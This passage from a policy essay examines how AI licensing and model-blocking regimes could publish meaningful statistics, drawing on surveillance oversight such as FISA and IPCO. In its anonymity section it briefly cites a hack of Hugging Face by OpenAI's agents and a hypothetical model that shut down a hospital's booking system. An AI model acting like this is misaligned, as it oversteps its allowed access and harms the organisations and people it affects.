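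The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophe much as California does. The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination, not a technical assessment. The developer would get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the Secretary explained in writing that there was no time.

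A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. To continue the block, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but would have to make a new finding for each renewal.

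Blocking one model for a year, using the maximum periods, would take the Secretary one provisional order, one final order and three renewals. A table of orders might therefore show five actions for one blocked model. The agency should publish the number of models blocked and the total number of days each was blocked.

The bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, which would go to congressional committees within three days. If a provisional order expired after 45 days without a final order following, the public might hear about it only from the company. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until there was a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. Provisional orders would therefore get the least outside scrutiny, even though they have the weakest evidence behind them.

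Some delay is defensible, because announcing a flaw while people are still using the model could help an attacker. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, that risk mostly disappears, and the Secretary could publish at least the dates, the restrictions and the outcome. The bill already requires a twice-yearly report to Congress listing every order issued, renewed, lifted or lapsed, and the results of hearings and court cases. Publishing an unclassified version would take little extra work.

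A developer could also apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. The bill requires publication if the Secretary lifts the order, but not if the application is refused. If the Secretary refused nine applications and granted one, the published decisions would include only the approval.

The bill is also weaker than the courts' necessity test in one respect, because the Secretary could issue an order even if the developer could remove the danger by other means. The order would only have to describe the corrective action. Issuing an order anyway is reasonable when the fix would take three weeks and the harm could occur within hours, but less reasonable when the developer could switch off one feature that afternoon. The agency should publish how many orders identified a fix, how long the developer took to make it, and how long the agency then took to lift the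 order.

One order could also apply to many models. Unless the order says otherwise, it would cover fine-tuned versions of the blocked model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. If the developer had let anyone download the model, there could be hundreds of these derived models, and most of their users might never have dealt with the developer.

The July bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make the statistics more complete, because officials couldn't use export controls for the same purpose. But they could still cite another national security reason, and a company might agree to an informal request, so officials should log informal requests too.

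Reports from the verification organisations would give outsiders something to compare the orders with. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that an organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary received seven referrals and issued no orders, the Secretary would have to explain why the expert warnings led to no action. Orders issued without any referrals would raise the question of what the Secretary knew that the organisations didn't.

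Outsiders couldn't easily get the underlying reports themselves. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the July bill would exempt them from freedom-of-information requests.

### Lessons from older licences

China's internet regulator publishes lists of the generative AI services that have completed its registration process. Customers can use them to check whether a chatbot is registered. But the lists don't show how strict the regulator is, because they leave out applications that were rejected or withdrawn. If the lists grew by 200 services in a year, the regulator might have received 205 applications or 2,000.

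The US export-control agency, which handles licences for advanced AI chips, sorts applications into approved, denied and "returned without action". The third category makes the approval rate ambiguous. Suppose exporters file 1,000 applications, and the agency approves 820, denies 30 and returns 150. It approved 82 percent of all applications, but 96 percent of those it approved or denied.

An export licence application might be returned because the exporter didn't need a licence, left out a document, or withdrew after hearing that a denial was likely. Returning an unnecessary application is harmless, but a withdrawal prompted by a likely denial is close to a refusal. An AI licensing agency could also report applications as approved, denied or returned, but it should break down the returned ones by reason.

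Britain screens company takeovers for threats to national security, and its annual report counts notifications, full reviews and final decisions separately. Similar counts from an AI agency would help outsiders choose the right denominator when they calculate how often it refuses approval. If companies notify a government of 1,000 deals, and it fully reviews 50 and blocks five, it has blocked 0.5 percent of the notified deals and 10 percent of those it fully reviewed. An ordinary buyer can use the first figure to estimate the chance of a block, but the second is more relevant once the buyer learns that the government wants a full review.

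Regulators should publish how long decisions take alongside these figures, because most of the burden may fall on deals that go through. If the 950 deals without a full review each wait 30 days, that adds up to 28,500 days of delay. Five blocks could easily be a smaller burden in total, even though they would get nearly all the press coverage.

The US Food and Drug Administration offers the best example of how to explain refusals. In 2025 it began publishing its "complete response letters", which tell a company why the agency hasn't approved its drug. Readers can see whether the problem was a dangerous side effect or a dirty factory, which a refusal rate wouldn't show. The first batch had more than 200 letters, but it covered only products that the agency later approved. Readers who took that batch as typical would have concluded that companies can always fix the problems. An AI agency that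 publishes its refusals should include those for models that were never released.

### Why ten applications a year are too few for a rate

Drug and export agencies decide enough cases for their approval rates to be informative, but an AI licensing agency might not. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that there are roughly five frontier AI companies. If each releases two models a year, the agency would receive ten applications a year, and a single refusal would lower its approval rate by ten percentage points.

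Suppose the agency approves all ten. The number of refusals that year is exactly zero, and nobody needs statistics to say so. But outsiders usually want to know how strict the agency is, meaning how often it would refuse models like these in the long run. The formula for a clean sample of re-reviewed decisions also gives the upper limit on this long-run refusal rate, p:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%

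So an agency that would refuse one model in four could still approve ten out of ten. (The 3/n shortcut puts the upper limit on the refusal rate at 30 percent, which is a bit too high because the sample is small.) If the agency refused one of the ten, the upper limit would rise to about 39 percent.

The real uncertainty is even larger, because the calculation treats the ten applications as independent. For example, if the agency trusts a company's safety team, it will probably approve both of that company's models.

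Comparing agencies doesn't help much either, because when each handles few applications, a difference in refusals could easily be due to chance. Suppose one country refuses none of its ten applications and another refuses two of its ten. If you scattered two refusals at random among the 20 applications, both would land in the same country 47 percent of the time.

Waiting for more data would take too long. Outsiders would need to see 59 approvals in a row before they could say with 95 percent confidence that the agency's refusal rate was below 5 percent. At ten applications a year, that would take about six years, and by then the models, the tests and probably the law would have changed.

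The same arithmetic applies to safety. If ten approved models go a year without a serious incident, up to 26 percent of similar models might still cause one.

With so few cases, outsiders can learn far more from the reasons for each decision than from the rate. They can read and compare ten decisions in an afternoon, much as the UK Supreme Court compared Bank Mellat with banks the Treasury had left alone. Suppose the agency refuses one model because it helped untrained testers complete six of the 20 steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and approves another that helped with seven. This looks unfair to the first company unless the agency explains the difference, for example by saying that the second developer agreed to check every customer's identity. Outsiders can then ask whether the agency offered the first company the same condition.

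To make this comparison possible, the agency should publish with each decision the test results it relied on, the threshold it applied, and the milder conditions it considered. It can usually report that a model completed six of 20 steps without revealing what the steps were.

### One invented year of licensing

An agency would need to keep a record for each model from the first inquiry onward. Suppose it tracks 18 models this way and counts a developer as very large if the company meets the July FRONTIER Act's definition, which requires over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

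| Field | Very large developers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Models in first inquiries | 8 | 10 |
| Dropped before filing | 1 | 7 |
| Final applications | 7 | 3 |
| Withdrawn after filing | 0 | 1 |
| Refused | 0 | 1 |
| Approved without conditions | 3 | 0 |
| Approved with conditions | 4 | 1 |
| Average days waiting for the agency | 60 | 70 |
| Average days waiting for the company | 30 | 140 |
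| Refusals later reconsidered | None to reconsider | 1, approved five months later |
| Approved models with a serious incident within a year | 1 of 7 | 0 of 1 |
| Other models released under an exemption | 4, one with a serious incident | 0 |

The agency initially approved eight models. That is 89 percent of the nine applications it decided, 80 percent of the ten that companies filed, and 44 percent of the 18 models in the inquiries. All three percentages are accurate, so a press officer could cite the highest and an opponent the lowest.

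The difference between large and small developers is much more revealing. The agency approved every application from the very large developers, but only one of the ten models from smaller developers was approved at the first attempt. Suppose the agency also publishes why the smaller developers dropped seven of their models before filing. They cited the cost or the wait for five, tests found a dangerous ability in one, and one turned out not to need a licence. The five dropped over cost or delay are the best evidence of obstruction in the table, even though the agency never refused them.

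The agency spent about as long on small developers as on large ones, but the small developers took almost five times as long to answer its questions. The agency may be asking for tests that only a large company can run quickly. It can still be at fault for a company's delay, so it should also publish how many rounds of questions it sent. A shared testing facility might help small developers more than a faster decision would.

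An agency should publish each condition it attaches to an approval, what danger the condition addresses and when it ends. "Approved with conditions" could mean a monthly phone call or a ban on selling the model abroad. An agency could have a 100 percent approval rate and still impose a very heavy burden if its conditions were so harsh that nobody could use the models.

The agency may have been right both to refuse the model and to approve it five months later if the developer added a safeguard in between. If nothing about the model changed, the agency either kept a safe model off the market for five months or approved a dangerous one.

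When an incident occurs after approval, the agency should say whether it had tested for the danger involved. If it had tested for the danger and missed it, the test needs improving, but if a customer used the model in a way nobody had foreseen, the approval may have been reasonable on the evidence at the time.

Exemptions are easy to overlook because the agency makes no decision about the individual model. In the invented year, 12 models came out through the normal process, eight with a licence and four under an exemption for small updates, so a third of them had no full review. One of those four had a serious incident. One incident isn't enough to show that the exemption is dangerous, but the agency should explain whether the update caused it.

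The rules can also let an exemption widen over time. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as California's law, and it would let officials raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, more of those models would fall outside the law. The agency's approval rate wouldn't change, so the agency should also publish how many models it knows of just below the threshold and what they can do.

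## Secrecy, small numbers and independent access

A list of AI models just below a licensing threshold would help outsiders judge whether the threshold is in the right place, but it would also help someone planning a cyberattack choose a model that nobody had checked. Some figures would be harmful to publish, so an oversight regime needs ways to withhold them that still let someone check its conduct.

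Security is the most familiar reason for secrecy. If an email company announced that it had received no surveillance orders last year, foreign spies would know to use its service. Incident reports may also contain trade secrets, such as how a company trains an unreleased model. Small counts can invade people's privacy. If a regulator reports one fake nude from a named school, the pupils will probably know who it depicts. Other details help people evade the rules. For example, some people will post up to four fake videos if they know that a platform suspends accounts after five.

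These reasons can justify withholding particular details, but rarely everything about a case. A trade secret in an incident report doesn't justify hiding how many reports the agency received. Embarrassment isn't a good reason to withhold information. When ODNI (2025) released a redacted surveillance ruling, it said it had checked that the redactions didn't conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, but someone else should do the checking, because ODNI reviewed the redactions with the agencies whose secrets they protected.

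### Between zero and 99.8 percent

A reporting band is a range that a regime publishes in place of an exact number. The US Department of Justice reported that orders for electronic surveillance targeted between 500 and 999 people in 2025. Between zero and 499 of them were US persons (mainly citizens and permanent residents).

Each band is fairly informative by itself. But suppose you want to know what share of the targets were US persons. The lowest possible share is zero. The highest comes from dividing the top of one band by the bottom of the other:

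499 / 500 = 99.8%

The published bands would be the same whether the court had let the government spy on no Americans or almost only on Americans.

In the same month, ODNI published much better figures, estimating 606 targets, of whom 49 (8.1 percent) were US persons. This count is slightly broader than the Justice Department's because it also includes physical searches and Americans abroad. If it includes everyone in the Justice Department's count, at most 49 of at least 500 people under electronic surveillance were US persons, or at most 9.8 percent. The second publication therefore narrowed the possible range from almost 100 percentage points to about ten, which left the bands with almost no value for secrecy.

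The Justice Department's letter is also inconsistent about secrecy. It gives exact figures for national security letters, which the FBI can use to demand records without a judge's approval. Excluding requests for basic subscriber details, the FBI made 7,519 of these requests about 1,962 US persons.

A regime that has to report counts in bands could also report the share in a band. "Between 5 and 10 percent of 500 to 999 people" would show roughly what share were American, which is what most readers care about. It would still hide the exact number of Americans, which could be anywhere from 25 to 99.

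### Twitter's exact numbers

American law also restricts what companies can publish about the national security demands they receive. Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2024), in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, give the government's account of how this happened. Before 2014 the government classified all such figures for individual companies. After the Snowden leaks, several companies wanted to publish numbers to correct what they saw as inaccurate press reports, and the government agreed to let them use bands. In 2015 Congress wrote four options into law. A company can use narrower bands if it merges more categories:

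| What the company separates | How often it reports | Width of band |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts of the surveillance law | Twice a year | 1,000 |
| Surveillance orders and national security letters, with less detail on the orders | Twice a year | 500 |
| Nothing, orders and letters combined | Twice a year | 250 |
| Nothing, orders and letters combined | Once a year | 100 |

Merging categories keeps the total fairly precise but hides the breakdown, which a proportionality check often depends on. In the invented quarter of takedown requests, about 25 percent of removals requested by officials were wrong, compared with 3 percent of those requested by the people depicted. The merged figure, 5.5 percent, would not have shown that officials' requests needed a closer look.

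In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report giving the exact number of each type of demand for the second half of 2013. The FBI blacked out the figures it considered classified, and Twitter sued, arguing that this violated its right to free speech. A district court ruled for the government, and in March 2023 a federal appeals court agreed in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*. The appeals court did so although it applied strict scrutiny, one of the most demanding constitutional tests, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

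The judges had read classified statements from officials. According to Fortune (2023), Judge Daniel Bress wrote that Twitter's figures could make adversaries aware of "what is being surveilled and what is not being surveilled". The court also expected other companies to want the same freedom, which would have let adversaries compare services. On January 8, 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the limits stand (SCOTUSblog, *X Corp. v. Garland*).

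EFF, a digital rights group, called the appeals court's ruling "a new low in judicial deference". The critics have a point about the procedure, since Twitter's lawyers couldn't see the classified evidence they had to answer. But the security argument is reasonable for one company's figures. It is much weaker for a national total, which doesn't tell a spy which service to avoid, and weaker still for most AI takedowns, because the uploader can already see that the video is gone.

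### Delay and added noise

Delaying publication keeps an operation secret while it is under way and still lets outsiders see the full figure eventually. It works well for a flaw in an AI model that the developer can fix within a month. In the meantime, however, people have to make decisions without the information. A regime should therefore set the publication date in advance, so that it can't hold the figure back until after an awkward vote.

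A regime can also add statistical noise, meaning a random number that it adds to the true count before publishing it. The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 census tables this way. In one common version, the chance that the published figure is wrong by more than t is

e^(−t/b)

where b sets the amount of noise. If b is 5, the published figure will be within 15 of the true one about 95 percent of the time. Adding or removing one person's case then changes the chance of any particular published figure by a factor of at most e^(1/5), or 1.22. A reader therefore can't work out with any confidence whether a particular girl's complaint is in the total.

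An error of 15 from added noise hardly matters when a regulator has made 400 removals, but a licensing agency that refused one model out of ten could end up publishing a count of 12 refusals, or minus nine. Noise also weakens checks against a second source. If the regulator reports 400 orders and platforms report receiving 410, the noise alone could explain the gap. And noise that protects one person won't hide a surveillance programme, because a count of 5,000 orders to one company would still be far above zero after the noise is added.

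### Redacted rulings and secret annexes

When there are few cases, a redacted ruling is usually more informative than any statistic. In January 2025 the FBI asked the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve a classified surveillance technique. The request raised a new legal question, so the court appointed an outside lawyer to advise it. The court then refused the request because the government hadn't shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, "each of the facilities or places" targeted.

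Congress had to receive the classified ruling within 45 days, and the public got a redacted version in July. The government removed details of the targets and the technology but left the legal reasoning. This case is presumably one of the three full refusals in the annual table, which gives no grounds for them. The published ruling shows which part of the legal standard the application failed.

Rulings can also show what happened after a refusal. In February 2025 the court rejected a plan to use Section 702, the programme for collecting foreigners' messages, against drug trafficking. According to ODNI, the court wanted the agencies' procedures to set a stricter standard for information about Americans. The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved them seven weeks later.

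If even a redacted ruling would reveal too much, a regime can give legislators a secret annex. They can then see the details but can't explain them to voters. The surveillance court issued another opinion on March 17, 2026, which the Justice Department sent to Congress in classified form. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office, quotes a letter saying that publication was expected within 15 days, so that the opinion could inform the Senate's debate on Section 702. The opinion wasn't published in time. In a letter to fellow senators on June 3, Wyden (2026) wrote that it described "serious abuses" and that the administration had refused to release it. The details were in a second, classified letter that senators could read in a secure office.

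Wyden has criticised Section 702 for years, and others might describe the opinion more mildly. The public had no way to tell whether his description was fair when the Senate was preparing to vote.

A regime should at least disclose whether a secret annex exists. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance, used to send the Prime Minister separate letters about matters too sensitive to publish. In his report for 2024, he wrote that he had not needed to send one that year.

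### Anonymity among five companies

Removing names protects people in a large group, but there may be only about five frontier AI companies. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was so widely reported that any useful description of it would identify OpenAI.

If readers can identify a company from one well-known incident, they can also learn about incidents that weren't public. Suppose an agency's summary calls the companies A to E. It reports that C's model shut down a hospital's booking system in May, and that C also had four minor incidents and filed two reports late. The hospital story was on the front page, so readers can identify C and connect it to the minor incidents and late reports, which the agency had promised to keep anonymous.

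Totals can also reveal an individual company's count. If five companies reported nine incidents between them and four of them announce that they had six in all, readers can work out that the fifth had three. If only two companies file reports, each can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's.

The agency could drop the labels A to E and list each incident separately, but outsiders then couldn't see whether one company was responsible for most of the incidents. It would often be better to name the companies and withhold the technical details, though some companies might then report less. If the agency decides that candid reports matter more than publishing names, it should let an independent inspector see the names, and it shouldn't promise companies anonymity it can't provide.

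### What people with access have found

Outsiders can't detect some faults in published figures. The FBI's published counts of searches for Americans' data under Section 702 are incomplete for both 2024 and 2025. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains that FBI agents could use a filter to pick out people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI didn't count this as a search. Justice Department overseers learned of the filter in August 2024, and the FBI stopped using it in early 2025. The Brennan Center notes that the public learned of the problem from a March 2025 court opinion.

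The department told the court that it lacked the historical data to check whether those searches were lawful, so nobody can correct the totals. The published rise of a third between the two years is therefore unreliable. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), which is more sympathetic to the FBI, points out that officials hadn't originally seen the filter as a separate search and now record its use as several searches. That may explain the mistake, but outsiders couldn't have found it in the annual table.

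British inspectors carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of police and other law enforcement agencies and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Inspections can find problems that warrant counts would not reveal. For example, inspectors asked MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to check their USB sticks, laptops and similar devices, and both found that a considerable number were missing. Some may have held top secret material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN.

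Access can fail if the inspected body decides what is relevant. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, inspectors noticed that some applications for overseas operations referred to documents they hadn't seen. The Foreign Office refused to hand them over, the first time any public authority had refused the commissioner a document. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary upheld the refusal, arguing that the documents were outside the commissioner's remit. The Foreign Office suggested that sharing a summary, as it had done before, "struck the right balance".

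A new Foreign Secretary took office that month. The commissioner, who had the power to compel disclosure, sent him a legal analysis and a formal demand for the documents, and received them in September. The inspectors succeeded because they had this power and knew about the documents, which the applications happened to mention.

Inspectors also depend on honest answers. MI5 twice assured IPCO that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are, but one of its officers had broken that policy when talking to a BBC journalist. According to IPCO, the agent's file contained evidence that should have prompted MI5 to investigate. Inspectors should therefore read the files and question the people who did the work before accepting an official assurance.

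### Who chooses, who pays and what comes out

| Checker | Who chooses the cases | Who pays | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| British inspectors | The inspectors | The government, through a budget the Home Secretary sets | An annual report, minus anything the Prime Minister withholds |
| Outside counsel at the US surveillance court | The judge | The court | Counsel's names, and redacted rulings |
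| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | The law, which requires review of certain authorisations | The government | Redacted decisions |
| Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act | The auditor, from the platform's records | The platform, which also picks the auditor | An audit report, minus confidential parts |
| Approved researchers under the same Act | The researcher, with a regulator's approval | Mostly the researcher's own funders | The results, free of charge |

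The Home Secretary sets the budget of the commissioner's office and also approves many of the warrants it reviews, which is an obvious weakness in the British arrangement. She gave the office £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 percent less than the year before. There is no evidence that she cut the budget to weaken oversight, but a legislature could remove that suspicion by setting the budget itself.

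In the U.S. surveillance court, outside lawyers can challenge the government's arguments only when a judge appoints them. The U.S. Courts must publish how often the surveillance court appoints such lawyers and how often it finds that an appointment isn't appropriate. The second figure is more useful because it shows how often the judges considered a new legal question without outside help.

Certain ministerial authorisations for Canada's intelligence agencies take effect only if the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, finds the minister's reasons reasonable. The published decisions include the commissioner's criticisms even of authorisations that went ahead. There are few enough decisions for one person to read them all, as there would be at an AI licensing agency. But the commissioner rules on the minister's file before an operation starts, so a separate body has to review what the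 agencies then do.

EU rules give more people access to platforms' records. The largest platforms must undergo an independent audit every year. A platform might prefer a lenient auditor, so the law bars firms that have recently sold it related services. Since late 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Platforms can object if a request would endanger security or trade secrets. These rules don't cover the files of the authorities that order removals, so a takedown regulator would have to open its own files for random re-review.

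### The case against transparency by numbers

Publishing figures takes staff time, and oversight bodies have little to spare. Applications to IPCO for communications data rose 31.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, and the office warns that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. Record-keeping can also discourage legitimate work. Just Security cites a report by the Justice Department's Inspector General in which FBI employees described "audit fatigue" that made some colleagues reluctant to search Section 702 data at all.

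People can also misread the figures. The published number of FBI searches about Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, but that count left out searches made with the filter. Supporters of the 2024 reforms still cited the drop as proof that the reforms had worked. The longer decline, from as many as 3.4 million in 2021, is also easy to misread because part of it came from a change in how the FBI counts searches.

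The most serious objection is that publication may reassure people without informing them. IPCO wrote that it could neither confirm nor deny that the government had issued any national security notices, which are secret orders to telecoms companies. It added that it was satisfied with the policies for handling them. Those policies may be sound, but readers learn only that IPCO is satisfied with them.

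The cost is a good reason to publish fewer, carefully chosen figures. A regime that numbers its cases from the start already has most of what it needs, and could drop any table that nobody uses. The risk of misreading is a weaker argument for secrecy, because people also draw wrong conclusions when they have no figures. Technology companies asked for permission to publish their numbers after the Snowden leaks because the public was already guessing. Clear definitions and raw counts would prevent some misreadings.

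False reassurance is harder to fix. Publishing more tables won't help if the counts behind them are wrong, so someone with access has to test the counts.

An oversight regime should give an independent inspector access to information instead of publishing it when even a rough figure would identify a person or help an attacker, or when judging proportionality depends on facts that no redacted version could include. For example, if a licensing agency refused models because they might help someone make a weapon, an inspector could examine every one of them without the agency publishing what they could do. But the inspector must be able to choose the cases, demand documents and publish conclusions without the agency's permission. The inspector should also publish how many cases they examined, how often they disagreed with the agency, and whether anyone refused them a document.
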